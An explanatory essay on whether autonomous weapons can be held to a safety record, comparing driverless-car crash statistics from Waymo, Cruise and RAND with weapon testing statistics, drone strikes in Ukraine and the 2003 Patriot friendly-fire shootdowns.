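# Autonomous weapons and whether a safety record can be demanded of them

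## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to demand a safety record

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Some are decades old, such as the naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim. Others are small drones with a camera and a cheap computer, and in Ukraine these have begun to kill people. Driverless cars can also kill by mistake, and regulators, courts and newspapers judge them largely by crash data, such as injuries per mile driven. People disagree about whether armed forces are obliged to provide comparable figures for their weapons, and whether anyone could make them do so.

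Some people predict that armed forces will send autonomous weapons to war without proof that they work safely, because commanders accept risks that no car regulator would. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that states keep fielding military AI without binding standards for its design, validation or deployment. Others argue that armed forces need reliable weapons and test them heavily, because a weapon that misses, breaks down or hits its own side loses battles. They can point to the approval process for American counter-drone weapons, which Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes as historically lengthy. But the Pentagon memo Vincent reports on is meant to reform that process, and a government impatient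 with slow approvals may also become impatient with slow testing.

### Who picks the target

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition, and that the American one depends on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. A person still decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and usually decides where and for how long it will search, but does not choose the specific target it hits.

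Very simple machines can therefore qualify. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then crashes into a target. It can home in on a radar that nobody has spotted beforehand, using tracking software that is crude by current standards.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop. The Phalanx gun on American warships is a standard example. In its automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire, while a sailor at a console can order it to hold fire. Supervision is less useful when the sailor has less time to notice a mistake, and an incoming missile can leave only seconds.

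A person steers a remotely piloted drone from a distance and decides when it fires. Such a drone can also be a ground vehicle. Mukhina (2026), in *War's next tech leap*, describes a Ukrainian machine gun mounted on a ground robot, which a soldier controls by tablet from a dugout sometimes hundreds of metres away. The gunner is out of danger but still chooses the target.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to people, who then decide. Project Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel are both in service. Neither is an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, though a person who approves each target in a few seconds may add little to what the software proposed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' category of "AI-LAWS" does include both programs, because it covers any system in which modern AI contributes to decisions about lethal force, with or without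 human oversight. They write that such systems are "already deployed worldwide", while the Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from the different definitions.

The hardest boundary to draw is between autonomous weapons and what the Department of Defense calls semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that follows a tank after a soldier has locked onto it is semi-autonomous. The operator may also select a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole type of tank. A drone programmed to attack any tank of a certain type in a given valley is therefore autonomous, even if its commander chose the valley carefully.

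### Weapons already in use

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators believe that no person was steering the drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside the drones that cost a few hundred dollars each, and the code showed what kinds of object the software could recognise. According to the investigators, an operator programs a drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, where the software picks a target, such as a propane tank.

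These findings come from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, but the published article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Whether that drone counts as autonomous is also open to argument. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the operators chose a category of target rather than a specific victim, which would make the drone autonomous under the American definition. One could reply that they chose this gas station and the software only determined where on the site to strike. The first reading seems better, since software that looks for propane tanks will target any it finds, but the case is close.

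It was probably not the first lethal use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a Ukrainian trial two years earlier in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut. The Ukrainian manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." But according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news report, nobody had documented a fully AI-controlled drone killing civilians before the July case.

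Such attacks are still experiments. Meduza reports that both armies use machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the United States wants the new command to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. Despite its name, the command's mission covers unmanned systems in general, including those that people pilot remotely.

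### What tests establish and what only use can

People who call for "proof" that a weapon is safe may mean several different things. An imaginary drone helps to distinguish them. A brigade wants it to hunt artillery. A soldier draws a five-by-five-kilometre box on a map and launches the drone, which searches the box for self-propelled guns and dives into the first one its software recognises. If it finds none within forty minutes, it lands.

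Verification is checking that the drone's makers built it to its specification. Suppose the specification requires the software to recognise 95 of every 100 guns in a library of test images, and the drone to turn back at the edge of the box. Engineers run the software on the images, fly the drone to the edge, and compare the results with the specification.

Validation checks whether the drone does what its users need under realistic conditions, and a drone that passed verification can fail it. Suppose nobody who wrote the specification thought about combine harvesters, and the software mistakes one harvester in thirty for a gun when seen from above. The drone meets its specification, but the brigade, which will be fighting across farmland in August, cannot use it.

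Operational testing is a trial of the finished drone by typical users in realistic conditions, including an opponent's actions. Ordinary gunners launch it instead of the company's engineers, while another unit plays the enemy by jamming satellite navigation, hanging netting over its guns and parking plywood decoys in the open. Because that unit is looking for weaknesses, it may find one within an hour that never appeared in the image library.

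Certification is a decision by someone with authority that the evidence meets a set standard. It adds no data of its own, so it is only as reliable as the standard and the tests behind it. It can also be limited to certain conditions. An official might certify the drone for open steppe but refuse to certify it for towns.

All of this can take place before the brigade goes to war with the drone. A safety record cannot, because it consists of data on failures and harm in real use, set against a known amount of use. That amount is the exposure. For cars it is usually miles. For the imaginary drone, suppose that after a year the brigade has logged 4,000 flights and 1,200 attacks, and that investigators have traced 9 attacks on the wrong object. The error rate is then

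9 ÷ 1,200 = 0.75% per attack, or 9 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 0.23% per flight.

Both figures are correct, and the manufacturer will prefer the second. To judge whether the drone is acceptable, someone must compare either figure with a human baseline, the rate of error when people do the same task without the autonomous system. The autonomous drone is an improvement if crews with remotely piloted drones hit the wrong object in 2% of their attacks over the same fields, but it is nearly four times worse if they do so in 0.2%.

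Calculating a death rate requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of flights. The Zaporizhzhia strike killed three people, but there is no flight total to divide those deaths by. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing these drones in the area since May, but a full count of the flights would have to come from Russia.

Nobody can demand a safety record for a weapon that has never been used. Read literally, a rule of "no record, no deployment" would permanently forbid every new weapon. A workable rule has to require test evidence first, then a record that begins with the first use, and it has to allow further use to be halted if that record is bad.

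### The failures to count

For cars the basic events are fairly plain: a crash, an injury, a death. A weapon is supposed to destroy things, so the record has to separate the harm its users wanted from the rest. The central category is the unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the commander and operator did not mean to attack. Five kinds of failure belong in the record:

- Attacks on civilians. The imaginary drone dives into a harvester and kills the driver. A harder case is the farmer who dies beside a real gun. The Department of Defense counts collateral damage as an unintended engagement only when it goes beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A record on that basis would leave out civilian deaths that the military judged lawful, whereas a road-death figure includes everyone who died.
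- Attacks on friendly forces. The brigade's own guns may be of the same model as the enemy's, and software that recognises the model cannot tell whose they are.
- Attacks on people who have surrendered. A gun crew climbs out with raised hands while the drone is already diving. The software has learned the shape of a vehicle and may have no means of registering surrender. To record the event, somebody has to know what the crew was doing in its last seconds.
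- Loss of control. The drone leaves its box, ignores an order to stop, or comes under the control of an enemy who has broken into its software.
- Failure to work when needed. The drone finds nothing although the guns are there, or hits one and does not explode, as happened to some of the Russian drones that Ukrainian investigators took apart.

The last item is a matter of safety as well as effectiveness, because soldiers who rely on the drone can die when it does nothing. Without it, a drone that never attacked anything would score perfectly. The Department of Defense guards against the same distortion in its definition of failure, which specifies that minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

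A useful record would also include causes. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, the immediate error was in how the drone flew, and better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved anyone. If a table listed these deaths under "wrong target", engineers would try to fix the wrong part of the drone.

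### Three senses of "can be demanded"

The question of whether a safety record can be demanded of autonomous weapons combines three questions, and people on opposite sides often answer different ones.

One question is whether the evidence can be produced. Somebody has to find out how often the weapon flew and what it hit, in a place where people are still fighting. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies behind enemy lines without a radio link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. That is too strong as a general statement, because Ukrainian experts recovered stored images and target types from some of the Russian drones that had not exploded and whose computers were not encrypted. But they depended on luck and an opponent's carelessness, so such finds don't amount to a safety record. If the evidence cannot be obtained, one of the two camps will conclude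 that the demand is unreasonable, and the other that nobody should use the weapon.

Another question is whether anyone is owed the evidence, and who. Those with a possible claim include the civilians who live where the weapon flies, the soldiers who fight beside it, and the citizens who pay for it. An army can reply that the enemy would learn how to beat the weapon from a published failure rate. That is a reason to show the figures to a cleared inspector or a parliamentary committee instead of the public, but a much weaker reason not to collect them.

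The remaining question is whether anyone can enforce the demand, such as a court, a legislature that controls the budget, or a buyer who can refuse delivery. The July strike is discouraging because no one outside Russia can make its army open its files, even though some of the evidence exists and the families of the dead have about as strong a claim to an explanation as anyone could. States did not create such a power at their weapons conference in Geneva in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status unsettled.

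## How driverless cars built a safety record, and how much evidence it took

Driverless cars on American roads have a safety record that the public can read, and officials have taken some of the cars off the road because of what they did. Building that record took hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The worst failures are rare, and measuring how often they happen takes a great deal of use, whether the machine is a car or a weapon.

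### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose testers fly the imaginary artillery-hunting drone in n mock attacks, and it never picks the wrong object. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. Call the chance of a wrong attack p, and assume that it is the same every time and that no attack affects the next. The chance of one correct attack is 1 − p, and the chance of n correct attacks in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a clean run would be very unlikely. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

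(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 300 attacks without an error, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the drone errs in no more than 1% of attacks. If crews with remotely piloted drones hit the wrong object in 0.2% of their attacks, the testers need 1,500 attacks without an error to show that the autonomous drone is no worse. A single error raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the testers need almost 2,400 attacks.

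The assumptions are easy to break. Three hundred attacks over the same field in the same clear weather provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials, because they can't reveal a weakness that only appears in fog. Writing on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, who points out that the reasoning also assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. Strictly speaking, testers therefore have to start again after a software update.

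### 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out what this means for cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet that wants to show that it is no deadlier, and that kills nobody while doing so, must drive

n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

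A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

That is the easiest version of the task. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate with reasonable precision, and to show that it is 20% better than human drivers. The distances below are in miles and assume 95% confidence.

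| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The company needs the 8.8 billion miles to observe enough deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. That requires about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The safer the cars are, the longer this takes. Driving the 11 billion miles would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement, and would take the hundred cars about 500 years.

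Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can measure its injury rate much sooner than its death rate. Larger improvements also take fewer miles to prove. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet only 5% less deadly than human drivers would need 215 billion miles to prove it. By the same formula, a fleet that injures 80% fewer people would need only about 2.5 million miles to show that it is better than human drivers.

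"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release, and that even simulation and other methods might not be enough to prove it. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years, almost always with a trained person ready to take the wheel.

### Waymo's record

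Google's project became the robotaxi company Waymo, which publishes its record online. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had about 180 crashes in which anyone reported an injury, 82% fewer than the estimated 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. Three crashes caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault.

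Although three is a small count, luck is a poor explanation for the gap between it and 58, because the 95% confidence interval for a count of three reaches only to about nine.

The figures of 1,020 and 58 are estimates, since no human drove those miles. Waymo starts from state records of crashes that drivers or others reported to the police, and from official estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then makes three adjustments, each of which could distort the result if it were done badly:

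- Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, and not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after only 100. Dividing crashes by total miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
- Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes than quiet ones. The resulting human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in both places.
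- Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, according to a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. This favours Waymo, but not by much. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The baseline covers all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones in old cars, so it doesn't show whether a sober driver in a new taxi would do as well as a Waymo. Nobody has public mileage data for such drivers, but a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, covering 25 million driverless miles, did compare Waymo with newer cars. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo also cannot adjust the baseline for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

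Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did one in *Rise of the machines* (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read the crash reports that driverless-car companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

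The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own, although the two teams used different methods. The institute's results varied by city, with 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

### What is still too rare to settle

Waymo does not yet report deaths separately from serious injuries, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its total distance is now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths, and even then it would only just show that the cars were no deadlier than average. At the national rate, about three people would die over that distance. The national rate is also a poor baseline for city taxis, since it includes lorries, motorcycles and every kind of road.

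In the meantime, Waymo relies partly on simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but people had caused those crashes, and the reconstruction could not include new kinds of mistake that only software makes.

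The evidence on some less severe outcomes is also uncertain. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, compared with about 13 expected of human drivers, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Freeways are a larger gap in the evidence, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them for a comparison and restricted its published results to surface streets.

### Who made the companies report

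California has required companies that test driverless cars on its public roads to report crashes since 2014. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began requiring similar reports nationwide in 2021. Human drivers often hide minor damage from their insurers, but a driverless-car company that hides a crash risks its business. Until NHTSA relaxed the rule in 2025, companies had to report even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park.

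NHTSA set up its database mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. It requires companies to report their crashes but not their mileage, which researchers need to calculate crash rates. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that Waymo's competitors do not. IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, which General Motors owned, and 10 involving cars from Zoox, which Amazon owns, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. The best-known safety record of any autonomous machine therefore depends on one company's decision to publish its mileage, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to do so.

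Small changes to the reporting form also matter. NHTSA removed the postcode of the crash from the form in June 2025 and restored it in September, so researchers have less information about where that summer's crashes happened.

Permits give regulators a different kind of power. In California, a company needs one permit to test cars without a driver and another to deploy them, and the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict either. Recalls go through the federal regulator and usually mean a software update for the whole fleet. The Miami Herald reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in early May 2026 because a software defect had made some drive onto flooded roads. Car owners can also sue, as several groups of Tesla owners in the United States and Australia have done over "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist. Those cars have a driver, but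 driverless cars have the same problem.

### Two tests of enforcement

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street at night and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensor that could detect her. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital (Cummings, 2026, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems*).

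Later that month the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. In 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million because its first crash reports had left out the dragging. The case shows the weak point of mandatory reporting, which is that the company that caused the harm writes the report. Enforcement worked here because the regulators obtained the video, could compare it with Cruise's account, and could punish the omission separately from the crash.

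California's action against Waymo in November 2026 is a different kind of test, because nobody had been hurt. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways. It restricted both the company's testing permit and its deployment permit (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

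Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo had already suspended freeway driving in May and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in which its cars entered closed construction zones. After that pause, a Waymo car entered a closed construction zone again. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the latest incursion happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". To return to California freeways, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets as well.

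The figure of 82% fewer injury crashes did not address the department's concern, because it covered surface streets and the problem was on freeways. It also counted only crashes with injuries, so it left out cars that drove past construction workers without hitting them. The crash statistics would have shown a problem only after cars had hit workers. A good safety record therefore needs to count near misses as well as harm.

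The three cars on Route 101 also show why the independence assumption is risky for software. Three human drivers who enter the same closure have probably made separate mistakes, but three cars running the same software may all have made the same one, which every other car in the fleet could repeat.

### The crashes that appeared after deployment

Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wanted to know what military planners could learn from all this. Armed forces rarely share data about failures of their AI, so she turned to the crash reports that NHTSA collects. She sorted self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four types:

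| Type of crash | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | A car brakes for something that is not there, and the driver behind runs into it |
| Unexpected action by others | 33% | Another driver knocks a pedestrian into the car's path |
| Missed detection | 10% | A car hits a pole or a gate |
| Planning error | 7% | A car sees a cyclist but chooses a path that the cyclist cannot avoid |

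According to Cummings, the developers had anticipated only the missed detections and the planning errors. The two largest types, 83% of the total, emerged after companies put the cars on public roads. If she is right, a weapon that has passed every test its designers could think of may still fail mostly in ways they did not foresee. She therefore argues that armed forces should test weapons physically, not only in simulation, and that people should certify military AI before use.

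Her largest category, false detections, is less certain than it looks because she infers it largely from the share of self-driving cars' crashes in which another vehicle hits them from behind. That share is about half, compared with around 30% for human drivers, but it could be higher simply because self-driving cars avoid most other crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven ones. If human drivers had 100 crashes, 30 of them of this kind, Waymo's cars would have about 32 crashes over the same distance, and 18 of those, or 56%, would be of this kind.

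Cummings looked at several companies in 2023, while this comparison covers only Waymo. It also does not show that phantom braking is harmless. NHTSA opened an investigation of Teslas after deaths and serious injuries. Cummings writes that researchers had long known such software could detect obstacles that do not exist, but they apparently did not foresee how often other people would crash into the car as a result. That depends on how closely others follow and how quickly they react, which is difficult to reproduce on a test track.

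Her account of the Cruise crash is more persuasive. No single component had to break for the car to drag the woman. A camera detected her just before the car registered a collision, but once she was underneath and out of view, the software no longer took her into account when it made the car pull over. To test for that failure, someone would have had to imagine another car throwing a pedestrian in front of the vehicle and the pedestrian staying trapped beneath it.

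### Whether the cars drive themselves

Cummings has a more basic objection to the whole record, which is that no company operates a true self-driving car. All of them, she writes, rely on remote staff who interpret confusing scenes for the car or take over the driving. On this view, claims that AI drives better than people are false because people are helping it.

Waymo replies that its remote staff give the car extra information in some unusual situations, and that an independent audit found the cars to be autonomous by the industry's standards. The company regards the staff as part of the design and as one reason it could expand safely.

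Both can be right, because they are discussing different things. Waymo's crash figures hold up well as a description of the software, car and remote staff working together, and it makes no difference to a pedestrian which of them prevented an injury. But the staff have been part of the system from the start, so the figures cannot show how the cars would perform without them. This matters for weapons because some operate without such help. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator, so nobody could have helped when their software could not interpret a situation.

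### Staged exposure, not proof in advance

Driverless cars were allowed on the road before they had proved their safety, and according to Kalra and Paddock they could not have proved it beforehand. People who want armed forces to meet the civilian standard sometimes assume that this proof was required. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, before its cars had driven any of the 50 million miles that IIHS later studied. The people of Phoenix shared their streets with the cars while Waymo was still building its safety record, and most of them had no say in it.

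Before that, Waymo had evidence from tests on closed courses and then on public roads with a person at the wheel. It also prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of a particular system is acceptable. Waymo distinguishes the safety case, which supports the decision to release the cars, from its crash data, which later show whether that decision was sound.

Waymo expanded slowly at first, to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, which limited how many people a hidden flaw could hurt. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that even in November 2026 the company had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas. The miles then accumulated quickly. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so in the following three months the cars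 drove about as far as in the whole period IIHS had studied.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that driverless cars may improve faster and save more lives overall if they are allowed on the road sooner, although a terrible early crash could turn the public against the technology. A company can start early only if it begins with a few cars in a few places and reports what goes wrong, and it loses its permission if the reports are bad or false. The same standard for weapons would require an army to start on a small scale, count both uses and failures, and answer to someone with the power to suspend the system.

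## Why a weapon's safety record is harder to establish

Waymo's figures are informative because its cars drive about four million miles a week on streets that change little from month to month. When a car hurts somebody, the police or a hospital usually finds out. The company knows which software each car was running, and outsiders can check its results. Autonomous weapons tend to lack several of these advantages, so evidence about their safety is slower to collect and easier to misread.

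### Three thousand attacks without a mistake

Suppose a defence ministry will buy the imaginary artillery-hunting drone only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its attacks are unintended engagements. By the rule of three, the ministry would need 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 attacks without an unintended engagement to show this with 95% confidence.

The calculation is a little longer if the drone makes one error. Let m be the average number of errors that a drone exactly at the limit would make during the trial. The chance that it makes none is about e^−m, and the chance that it makes exactly one is about m × e^−m. The testers want these two chances to add up to only 5%:

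e^−m × (1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is m ≈ 4.74, and a drone that errs once in 1,000 attacks would make that many errors, on average, in about 4,700 attacks. The testers need about 6,300 attacks if the drone makes two errors, and about 10,500 if it makes five.

The testers also have to decide the length of the trial before they start. If they stop at 3,000 attacks when there has been no error, but continue to 4,700 when there has been one, a drone exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass and will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

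Even a good weapon can easily fail such a trial. A drone that errs once in 2,000 attacks has half the error rate the ministry allows, but its chance of completing 3,000 attacks without an error is only e^−1.5, or about 22%. A drone would have to err only about once in 10,000 attacks to have roughly a three-in-four chance of passing.

The brigade in the earlier example made 1,200 attacks a year, so it would need two and a half years to reach 3,000. Every real attack also destroys a drone. An army that uses drones on the scale seen in Ukraine could reach that number much faster. Weapons such as missile defences may fire only a few times in a war, so real use will never provide enough firings.

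### Errors that nobody sees

These calculations assume that testers recognise an error when it happens. On a test range they usually do, but behind enemy lines the brigade may learn only that the drone dived. Suppose investigators would discover one wrong attack in five. Then 3,000 attacks with no known error provide as much evidence as 600 fully observed attacks, and the upper bound on the error rate is 3 ÷ 600, or 1 in 200. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 again would take 15,000 attacks. Investigators would also have to guess the one-in-five figure, because they cannot count the errors they missed.

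Some errors are also much easier to find than others. Soldiers attacked by their own side's drone will report it within minutes, but if the drone hits a farmhouse in enemy territory, the brigade may never hear about it. A record built from known errors would therefore tend to understate harm to civilians more than harm to friendly troops.

### Decoys, bad weather and new software

Unlike a driverless car, which other drivers rarely try to trick, a weapon faces an enemy with every reason to trick it. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because of camouflage. According to 2024 Pentagon figures in the same article, Maven, the American decision-support system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below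 30%. Current software may be much better, but anyone who had tested that version mostly on clear days would have badly overestimated its accuracy in bad weather.

A new enemy tactic can suddenly have the same effect. Suppose the imaginary drone has completed its 3,000 attacks without an error when the enemy starts fixing steel pipes to abandoned farm lorries so that they look like guns from above. If the drone meets these lorries in 5% of its attacks and mistakes half of them for guns, its error rate is now 2.5%, or 25 times the limit. The 3,000 attacks are still good evidence about fields without fake guns, but they provide none about the lorries. The enemy will put out more fake guns once it sees that they work.

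Engineers can cope with gaps in traditional tests because they understand the physics between the test points. If they know how far a gun fires at 30 degrees and at 40 degrees, they can calculate its range at 35. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains that this often fails for machine learning because small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and testers have no underlying theory to predict what happens between the cases they tried. The Pentagon's test office concludes that comprehensive testing is unrealistic for such systems, and that assessment has to continue after the armed forces start using them.

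Military planners use a nine-step scale of technology readiness, on which a prototype that works in an operational environment reaches level 7. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that an AI system can reach this level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a vision system trained mostly in deserts may struggle in a jungle, and one successful demonstration would not reveal this weakness.

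In the example, engineers would probably respond to the fake guns by retraining the drone's software, which could fix the problem with lorries but create a new one with harvesters. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what changed. Nearly all of it applies after an update to the battery display, but very little may apply after the target recogniser is retrained. If the brigade receives a new recogniser every month and makes 100 attacks with each, even a month without errors shows only that the error rate is below about 3%. The yearly total would look far more impressive, but it would combine results from what are effectively twelve different weapons.

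Some systems change without any update. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and what each assumed about the system under test. They found that AI agents, which choose their own sources and tools and remember earlier work, undermine those assumptions. An agent that has accumulated a month of memories is no longer quite the system the testers examined. This is a bigger problem for planning software than for a drone that destroys itself on its first attack.

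### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile system shows how these difficulties combine in a real weapon. Its radar and computer track and classify aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode it is an operator-supervised weapon, like the Phalanx gun. The US Army deployed it in the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, where its most important task was to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles.

Early on March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide what to do. Their equipment queried the aircraft's identity and received no answer, and they fired. Their missile killed both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

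A British board of inquiry found several contributing causes:

- The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, although the board thought they should have reflected what Iraq actually had.
- The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, with too little on spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of who was in the air.
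- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without its crew knowing.

On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had misidentified the Hornet as a ballistic missile. A Patriot radar had also locked onto an American F-16 between the two shootdowns. The F-16's pilot fired a missile at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

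In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It criticised the system's identification equipment, the poor sharing of information about the airspace, and Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Training exercises had already exposed the identification problem, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

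The panel's most useful point was about numbers. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Dozens of batteries were watching the same airspace and had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. Counting only the nine missiles and the two aircraft, the error rate is

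2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005% per friendly sortie, or 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18% per engagement.

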